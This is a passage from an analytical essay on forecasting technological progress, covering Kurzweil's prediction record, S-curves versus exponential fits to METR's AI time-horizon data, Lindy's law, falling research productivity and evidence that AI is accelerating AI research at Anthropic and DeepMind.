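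The choice of technologies may also make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Suppose ten products each become 10% cheaper every year during the 1950s, and five of them then stall. Manufacturers lose interest in those five and nobody compiles their prices, so a database built decades later contains only the five that kept improving. Extrapolation would do very well in hindcasts on that database, even though a forecaster who extrapolated all ten trends in 1960 would have been wrong about half of them.

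The choice of technologies may have biased these results too. The main condition for including a technology was that data existed, and Lafond and colleagues warn of "a strong sample bias" because their series come from published examples of falling costs. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. One was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave it out. Restoring the 13 might change little, because the method can also forecast a flat cost, but products that never reached the database would still be missing.

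The sample is also lopsided. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemical, including metals such as aluminium, and only four as electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it stops just before the oil crisis. Farmer and Lafond tried removing half of the technologies at random and got similar results. This shows that no small group of technologies drives the findings, but it doesn't test for the bias towards chemicals, because a random half of the sample has about the same mix of industries.

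Other flaws in the data may instead make the forecasts less accurate. For example, the price series isn't adjusted for how much better television sets became. Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner measurements would improve the forecasts.

### What can be extrapolated

The hindcasts support extending a technology's own well-measured trend for a few years, with wide margins of error, but not borrowing a rate from elsewhere. Farmer and Lafond pooled the 53 technologies to estimate the usual size of forecasting errors, but they took each technology's rate of improvement from its own record because the rates ranged from about 1% to 57% a year. Someone who knew that neoprene became 2% cheaper each year would have learned almost nothing about transistors. For the same reason, the nine-year doubling time of top human speed is no guide to how fast software will improve.

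A trend in cost also can't be used to predict reliability. Nearly all the series track unit cost, and none tracks how often the product failed. Improving one can even make the other worse. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, which has affected the price of coal and nuclear power. To predict how often an AI system will make a mistake next year, a forecaster would need a record of its past mistakes.

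### Predictions based on general acceleration

Kurzweil was bolder than Farmer and Lafond. He assumed that exponential growth in computing would spread to other fields, and predicted which products people would be using by certain dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009, so his forecasts are unusually easy to check.

In the most careful check, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale, from true through "cannot decide" to false. One volunteer graded all 172. A second group, organised separately, graded more harshly. Kurzweil had already graded himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), where he found three of 147 predictions wrong.

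| Who did the grading | Statements | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" | 2% (another 12% partially correct) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |

Much of the gap comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also counts predictions that were a few years early as essentially correct because, he says, he was forecasting by decade.

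Another problem is deciding what counts as a separate prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first as false and the second as true, then asked why they counted as two predictions. Kurzweil also stood to benefit from a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes a training institute he co-founded, which charged $15,000 for nine days of teaching about exponential technologies, and argues that such ventures depended on the credibility of his vision.

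Still, 30% to 42% accuracy is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, and far better than guessing. Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of them and judged about half to be flatly false.

In *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found a much lower share, 7%, to be accurate. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because it reflects one person's strict reading of a different list. In *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reader recommends the piece but says Luu's way of judging track records is quite different from their own.

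Luu argues that Kurzweil's predictions went wrong because he assumed accelerating growth in almost every field and overstated the evidence to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a year. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Extending the American trend would have given a forecast of about two more years of life expectancy per decade. Kurzweil instead applied a trend from computing, because he thought medicine was turning into an information technology and would speed up.

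Luu found similar habits in other well-known futurists, none of whom scored above 10%. Of the people he graded for comparison, Steve Yegge did best. Yegge, a programmer, made predictions about his own industry over the next five to ten years and got about half right. Luu also credits the economist Bryan Caplan with a perfect record, but Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash predictions. Luu chose these comparison cases from memory, knowing that they had done well, so they are weak evidence that expertise helps. Forecasters of AI test scores, by contrast, have more often expected too little progress.

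Kurzweil predicted trends in computing itself better than he predicted what people would do with the cheaper computers. He reports that computing continued to follow his graphs after he published them. But a product also needs working software and willing customers, and a price trend doesn't show whether it will have either.

Even the predictions that came true were mostly about whether a technology would exist. Kurzweil predicted that telephones would translate speech by 2009. None were on sale in June of that year, but by December translation apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone, and he counts this as a success. His account doesn't include the apps' error rates, which a doctor would want to know before using one to explain a dose to a patient.

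## Telling continued growth from the start of a plateau

An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential, which is why Stine could not tell from his graphs which curves would keep rising.

### Why an early bend is hard to see

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic,

L(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where C is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. That date is also the inflection point. Before it, each year's gain is larger than the last, and after it, each is smaller. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference, and the curve nearly matches the exponential E(t) = Ce^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the first formula by the second gives

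L/E = 1 − L/C.

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high, but the S-curve has only one doubling left.

The forecasts differ much more than the data do. Suppose a measure is now at a tenth of its ceiling. The table shows its future value as a multiple of today's, with time measured in doubling periods at the early growth rate.

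| Time from now | If growth stays exponential | If it follows the S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 doubling time | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 doubling times | 8 times | 4.7 times |
| 6 doubling times | 64 times | 8.8 times |

The exponential and the S-curve differ by only 10% today, and someone planning one doubling time ahead can ignore the difference. Six doubling times ahead, the exponential forecast is about seven times too high if the S-curve is right.

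Measurements of AI are too noisy to show the gap between an exponential and an S-curve halfway to its ceiling. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The choice of test tasks alone leaves recent estimates uncertain, often by a factor of two in either direction, which is as large as the gap.

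Some of this error doesn't affect the doubling time, because if the human working times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

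Errors that affect only the newest models are more serious, because a slowdown would appear in their results first. METR has few long tasks and thinks it has probably overestimated how long people need for many of them. Correcting this might lower the newest models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. If it is 30%, a trend that looks perfectly exponential could already be at 30% of its ceiling.

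Small errors can also greatly change the estimated ceiling. Rearranging the formula above gives C = L/(1 − L/E). Suppose the exponential predicts a horizon of 13.3 hours for the newest model. A measured horizon of 11 hours then implies a ceiling of about 64 hours, 13.2 hours implies a ceiling of about 1,760 hours, and 14 hours implies no ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

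The unit of measurement can also change the shape of a progress curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Steady improvement would have looked like a speed-up as the horizon approached 30 minutes and a slowdown after that.

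### An S-curve fitted to AI's record

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI's trend might already be levelling off. METR had found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months and saw no sign of a slowdown. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their February 2026 preprint.

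That date implies a low ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted curve passes close to the data, so its ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the data. The S-curve had an error of 27 and METR's exponential had an error of 340. The units appear to be squared minutes, which would make the typical gap about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

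This apparently decisive win depends on measuring the errors in minutes. If an early model has a horizon of 1 minute and the curve predicts 6, the prediction is wrong by a factor of six but adds only 25 to the total squared error. If a recent model has a horizon of 160 minutes and the curve predicts 150, the prediction is only 6% off but adds 100. The newest models therefore dominate the fit, and six years of earlier growth hardly affect it. With logarithms, which treat equal percentage errors equally, the early model's error would count several hundred times as much as the recent one's.

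Neither choice is wrong, and someone who cares only about next year's models might reasonably give recent ones more weight. But the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its length, so the newest models have the largest errors in minutes, and fitting in minutes gives the most influence to the least certain measurements. The comparison also used the error in minutes to assess METR's exponential, which METR had fitted to the logarithms.

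#### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also had a theory of why growth would slow. They thought that ordinary language models had improved quickly while developers could keep adding data and computing power, and then levelled off as this became too expensive. A second technology, training models to reason step by step before they answer, kept progress going from September 2024. Their model multiplies the two:

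h = g₁ × B(t) × (1 + g₂ × R(t)).

Here h is the time horizon, B is a logistic curve for the base model, and R is a logistic curve for reasoning, which applies only to models with reasoning. The constants g₁ and g₂ set the size of each contribution. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve, so this version allowed growth to continue for longer than the single S-curve did.

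The model with two S-curves had an error of 204, worse than the single S-curve but better than METR's exponential. When Ge and colleagues replaced both S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875. The two-part exponential model could have matched METR's curve almost exactly, with an error of about 340, if its reasoning part had been set close to zero. It did far worse because they had fitted it differently, to the pass rates on individual tasks. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting methods as well as the shapes of the curves, and is weak evidence for an S-curve.

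Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems in the preprint. They say the comparison is unfair because the methods differ, their models have more parameters, and they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. They add that the assumption that the two technologies multiply still needs checking. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

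### What the next models did

The preprint's 15 models did not include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its list on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, slightly above the ceiling of the fitted S-curve. With errors of a factor of two, this result alone could not show whether growth was continuing or levelling off.

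The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". However, the releases did not measure the new models' horizons, which METR did not publish until 20 February. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

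The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than two and a half times the ceiling of four and a half hours, but the two figures are based on different sets of tasks. METR (2026) had switched to a larger set in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about seven hours. Opus 4.6 was probably above that too, although the lower end of the interval around its estimate was not.

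Later results were much less ambiguous. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The single S-curve had failed, and the results also cast doubt on the two-part model, which predicted that gains from reasoning would start to fade after June.

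The long-run exponential trend also gave too low a forecast. GPT-5's revised horizon was about three and a half hours, and Opus 4.6, released six months later, measured 12 hours. The long-run doubling time of seven months predicts about 6.4 hours for that date, while METR's revised doubling time for models since 2023, 131 days, predicts about 9.3 hours. The faster trend came closer, but both forecasts are within the measurement error.

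Forecasters shouldn't always go higher. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. After one surprising result, from Opus 4.6, she raised her guess more than fourfold, to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is much nearer to her first forecast. The tasks had changed and the year was not over, so this doesn't settle which forecast was better.

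A real slowdown may not be a plateau. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the fast growth since 2024 is temporary and the doubling time returns to seven months. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still have made time horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would have. On a graph, the return to slower growth would look like the bend in an S-curve, so a forecaster would need more data to tell whether growth was leveling off or continuing exponentially at the slower rate.

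### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the preprint as his main example of a plateau that people announced too early. He accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but argues that there is no particular reason for this to happen just when someone analyses it. He gives two other examples. The United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling, and official forecasters kept predicting that solar power would stop growing.

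These cases show that people can call a plateau too early, but not how often they do. Alexander chose them because the forecasts had failed. A similar list of failed forecasts of continued growth would include Stine's and Toffler's.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. In an epidemic, for example, growth is limited by the number of people who can still catch the disease, and forecasters can estimate that number before growth slows. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. When the cause of a trend is unknown, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

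The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Call its age a and its total lifespan T. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than x further years if T is greater than a + x, or in other words if a/T is less than a/(a + x). The chance that a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below a/(a + x) is a/(a + x) itself. Therefore

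P(lasts more than x more years) = a/(a + x).

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, so a = 7. The chance that it lasts more than two further years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22% for it to end sooner. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years. (Seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the formula gives so much weight to very long lifespans.)

Those long lifespans suggest that the rule cannot be taken literally. It gives the trend a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 63 years. At one doubling every seven months, that would be 108 more doublings and a horizon far longer than the age of the universe. We can rule that out, so we know something about how the trend must end. This matters much less for the two-year figure, because even at the recent pace, two years is only about seven doublings.

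#### Does getting older make a trend safer?

Under Lindy's law, a trend becomes more secure as it ages. This makes sense for a book that has stayed in print for a century, but a ninety-year-old should not expect to live another ninety years. An S-curve with a fixed ceiling is more like the person, because each doubling leaves fewer doublings before the ceiling. We cannot use Lindy's law to determine whether AI's trend has a fixed ceiling. If it does, seven years of growth have brought it closer to the end. If it has no ceiling, or if the ceiling keeps moving, those seven years are a reason for confidence.

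It is also doubtful that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, as Lindy's law assumes. People tend to ask how long a trend will last once its results are spectacular, and in transport they were often asking shortly before the trend stopped. For example, a traveller in 1958 who applied Lindy's law to 58 years of rising intercontinental travel speeds would have expected speeds to keep rising for another 58 years.

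In AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. If such a period is equally likely to end in any year, the chance that it ends within two years is about 10%, less than half of Alexander's 22%. The survey is not a representative sample, so this estimate is no more authoritative than his, but it shows that Lindy's law doesn't always give the more optimistic estimate.

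#### When did the trend start?

The answer also depends on the starting date, which people chose in hindsight and could have set differently with equal justification. Astral Codex Ten describes 2019 as a somewhat arbitrary date for the start of the era in which developers made models better mainly by making them bigger. It is also the year of GPT-2, the first model in METR's series.

| Start date | What began then | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
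| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 and the era of scaling | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024 | Reasoning models and faster growth | 2 years | 50% |

The last row matters most to anyone relying on the recent doubling time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived. Horizons have grown since 2019, but growth at the current rate began only around 2024. By Alexander's rule, that faster growth has an even chance of ending within two years.

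Choosing the start date afterwards also introduces a bias. An analyst who looks back for the longest period that fits a straight line on a logarithmic graph will tend to find an old trend, and Lindy's law then makes that trend look likely to continue. Lindy's law would be more convincing here if someone had fixed the start date, the measure and the definition of an ending in advance.

Alexander applies the law to the time until a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up. By that definition, the trend that started in 2019 ended in 2024, when growth accelerated. So the 22% is the chance of any change in shape within two years, including faster growth and slower growth that still continues, as well as a plateau.

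Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some level should either explain what will stop it or accept Lindy's law as the default. That is fair, but people who say AI will reach that level by a given date should meet the same demand. A 78% chance that a trend continues for two years is a good reason to prepare for better tools but not to stop checking their work, particularly since the trend tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time.

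### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Alexander and the Pennsylvania researchers agree that individual methods level off, but they disagree about whether to expect further breakthroughs by default. Ge and colleagues say that METR's forecast amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving.

A series of inventions can produce steady growth even if the gains from each one run out. Suppose each invention multiplies performance by ten over three years and then adds nothing more. If a new one arrives every three years, performance keeps growing at the same average rate, doubling about every eleven months. On a logarithmic graph covering thirty years, the separate S-curves would merge into something close to a straight line.

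If the interval between inventions stretches to six years, a three-year plateau will follow each burst of growth, and the average doubling time will rise to nearly 22 months. If no more inventions come, growth will stop within three years. In all these cases, the data look the same until the next invention is overdue.

For growth to stay exponential, each invention also has to multiply the time horizon. If each one only adds an hour, the horizon grows in a straight line and the doubling time keeps getting longer. It is hard to test whether inventions in AI multiply, but Ge and colleagues think it realistic because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better.

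Their preprint includes a theorem about growth from a fixed supply of inventions. The theorem concerns the product of k logistic curves that all grow at the same rate at first and have evenly spaced inflection points. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product initially grows k times as fast as any single curve. Each curve stops contributing to growth soon after its inflection point. With three curves, the growth rate falls from three times a single curve's initial rate to twice that rate, then to the rate itself, and finally to almost zero.

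So this product starts to slow at the first inflection point, long before the last curve levels off. Growth stays at a constant rate only if a new curve starts rising each time an old one finishes. The theorem therefore describes what happens after invention stops, but we can't use it to determine whether invention has stopped.

#### Will the next invention arrive in time?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists landmarks on the way to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He then uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for another invention as important as the transformer. Because the transformer is nine years old, the law gives an even chance of one arriving within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three.

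The shrinking gaps in the list are weak evidence that inventions are speeding up. As with Kurzweil's milestones, recent steps are easier to remember, and the reasoning models of 2024 may look like a minor refinement by 2050. The list also contains a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. Alexander replies that the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI systems will increasingly help them, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

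He offers these figures to people who think language models will hit a limit, to persuade them that a successor could come soon. But they also imply a 75% chance that the next invention on the scale of the transformer is more than three years away. If language models stopped improving tomorrow and only an invention of that size could restart progress, the plateau would probably last several years.

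Alexander expects a much shorter interruption. He thinks AI companies would spend a few months testing proposals they already have, then use the computers they had already built to scale up whichever worked. Smaller inventions might also be enough, as reasoning was in 2024. By Lindy's law, another invention of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within eight months and a 50% chance within two years. But these estimates are based only on the dates of past inventions and don't account for how good the companies' untried proposals are.

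## What keeps a technology improving

Lindy's law is meant for cases where we don't know why a trend exists, but we know something about the causes of progress in most technologies. Progress requires researchers, money to pay them, physical room for improvement and customers who want the result. If any of these runs out, the trend slows or stops, however long it has lasted.

### The research behind Moore's law

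Chips have kept to Moore's law for half a century, which can make it look as if they improve by themselves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much work each doubling took. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of semiconductor researchers by dividing annual research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of people the whole budget could have hired. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year, but by the end of the period studied, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes, therefore fell by about 6.8% a year.

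Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. That is awkward for Kurzweil's claim that a new method takes over whenever an old one runs out. If new inventions fully made up for diminishing returns in old ones, productivity across the whole economy should have held steady. (Economic growth is a crude measure of invention, though, since it also changes for other reasons.)

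*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research from What's New Under the Sun, notes exceptions such as cotton and wheat, whose yields kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research effort. The review also considers whether the studies measure the wrong thing, since chip researchers work on more than density. But their productivity could have stayed constant only if the share of their effort spent on density fell from 100% to about 5%, which seems too large a drop to believe.

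Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. This is fair, but anyone who extends an exponential trend assumes a constant percentage rate of improvement, and sustaining that rate in chips took more and more researchers.

A small addition to the equation shows how many more. Let A be chip density and S the number of researchers, and suppose that progress gets harder as A rises:

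growth rate of A = αS/A^β.

Here α and β are constants. The growth rate stays the same only if S grows as fast as A^β. With density growing at 35% a year and researchers at 6.8%, β is about 0.2, and each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, the growth rate would have fallen gradually, halving in about 15 years. A straight line on a logarithmic graph can therefore depend on a steep rise in effort that the graph doesn't show, and the line will bend if the effort levels off.

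### Apollo and Concorde

Physical limits explain part of the plateau in transport, but they didn't stop people from returning to the Moon. NASA's share of American federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, three years before the first landing, and had fallen to about 1% by 1975. In 1970 the agency cancelled its last three planned landings, and parts of the leftover rockets are now in museums. The government had paid for Apollo mainly to beat the Soviet Union, and further landings would have added little to that victory.

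Concorde flew for 27 years, so the engineering worked, but it carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel for each of them as a jumbo jet. Its sonic boom also kept it off most routes over land. Other airlines dropped their options to buy it, and the 14 aircraft that entered service all went to British Airways and Air France. With so few sales, nobody had a good reason to pay for a faster successor.

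AI has a broader market than either, so one government or a few airlines can't end its progress by losing interest. But demand also influences which qualities improve. Most passengers preferred a cheap seat to a fast one, and airliners became cheaper to fly without becoming faster. If AI companies can earn more by extending their tools to harder tasks than by reducing mistakes, they have a reason to focus their research on the harder tasks.

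### When nobody knows where the limit is

Apollo's engineers knew what a Moon landing required. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks AI researchers are in a worse position. He compares today's AI to early aircraft, which went on to transform war, trade and travel, and human-level intelligence to the Moon. No amount of work on aircraft will get anyone to the Moon, because the trip needs rockets, which work on different principles.

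Brooks adds that we don't know how hard it will be to reach human-level intelligence, even with the right invention. He compares this difficulty to the depth of a "gravity well". If the Earth were twice as wide, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody knew enough chemistry and physics to work out whether such rockets would be powerful enough.

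The analogy describes an unknown limit well, but it isn't evidence that current methods are near one. Brooks says he began with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. He wrote it about 117 years after the Wrights' first flight, before the models whose time horizons grew from minutes to more than a day. A reader pointed out in a comment under the piece that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, whereas partial successes in AI are useful. A tool that files tax returns unattended may not need human-level intelligence, so it could arrive even if Brooks is right to doubt that current methods will reach that level.

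### What AI's progress runs on

Developers have made AI better partly by using more computing power to train it. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that the computing power used to train a model has grown three- to fourfold a year. Chips improve much more slowly, so most of the increase has to come from buying more of them.

This can't go on for long. Suppose that each year training compute grows 3.5-fold and a dollar buys 35% more computing, in line with growth in chip density. Spending would then have to grow about 2.6-fold a year. A company that spent $10 billion on training in 2026 would need about $1.2 trillion in 2031. *METR Time Horizons* likewise puts the cost of continuing the scale-up after 2030 in the trillions, and forecasts slower AI progress if companies can't pay it.

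Electricity and chips could run short at around the same time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power would be the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Both would still allow a training run in 2030 with about 10,000 times the computing power that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That is about 3.7-fold growth a year, so by this estimate the trend could continue until 2030, but with little room to spare.

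Another source of growth may run out sooner. Since 2024, developers have put more and more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If this takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold by adding 9% to the total. Once it takes half, doubling it means raising the total by half or giving up all other training. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that this limit would slow progress in 2026 or 2027.

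The same post gives a reason to doubt that compute is so important. Time horizons began to grow about twice as fast in 2024, but compute growth did not speed up to match, so researchers must have found ways to get more from the compute they had. A shortage of chips would therefore probably slow AI progress without stopping it.

Research effort has risen steeply as well. What's New Under the Sun describes a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the people publishing in several branches of machine learning and compared the totals with progress on standard tests. In computer vision, the number of researchers grew about tenfold, but annual percentage gains did not visibly increase, as was also the case with chips. Companies can't keep multiplying their human researchers by ten, so a steady rate of progress eventually requires some other source of effort.

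### A product that helps to design its successor

AI itself might be the source of further improvements. An AI model can write code, run experiments and analyse the results for the people building its replacement, whereas a faster aircraft does little to help engineers design the next one. This feedback loop, which transport never had, is the best reason to expect AI to improve faster than transport did.

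As with the feedback in Kurzweil's model, what matters is how strong the loop is. In the equation for chips, let A now stand for how capable AI is, and suppose that research effort rises in proportion to A^γ because better AI does more of the research. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(γ − β).

If γ is greater than β, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one needs, and progress speeds up. If γ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work.

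#### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to measure how much AI research and development is speeding up inside a company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records, including test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

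The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
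| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing the assumed distribution of test-task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger. METR's team was not unanimous in its overall judgement.

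METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 in the third row. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at the faster rate after the jump.

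METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR judged AI's share from records and interviews because it could not compare Anthropic with a company that had the same staff and chips but no AI assistance. One researcher it interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

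Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and METR was free to say where the redactions mattered, but readers still have to take the unpublished part of the case on trust.

#### What a doubling would require

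Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. Doubling the overall pace without faster growth in compute therefore requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.

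Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power are equally important to discovery, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the boost needed at present is about tenfold.

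In informal polls where they voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement doesn't prove much, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate.

#### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind looked for a similar effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up. It published this result in October with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational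 investment.

In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The term means AI that helps build better AI. His remark seems to contradict the October finding, but both could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI might be doing a large share of the research and only just keeping progress at its old rate. The lab may also have changed its view of newer models. An interview remark without a number is weaker evidence than a measurement, so DeepMind's record still counts against assuming that what METR found at Anthropic is true everywhere.

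### How far to extend the speed-up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, takes METR's result to mean that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group puts this five months ahead of its scenario. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

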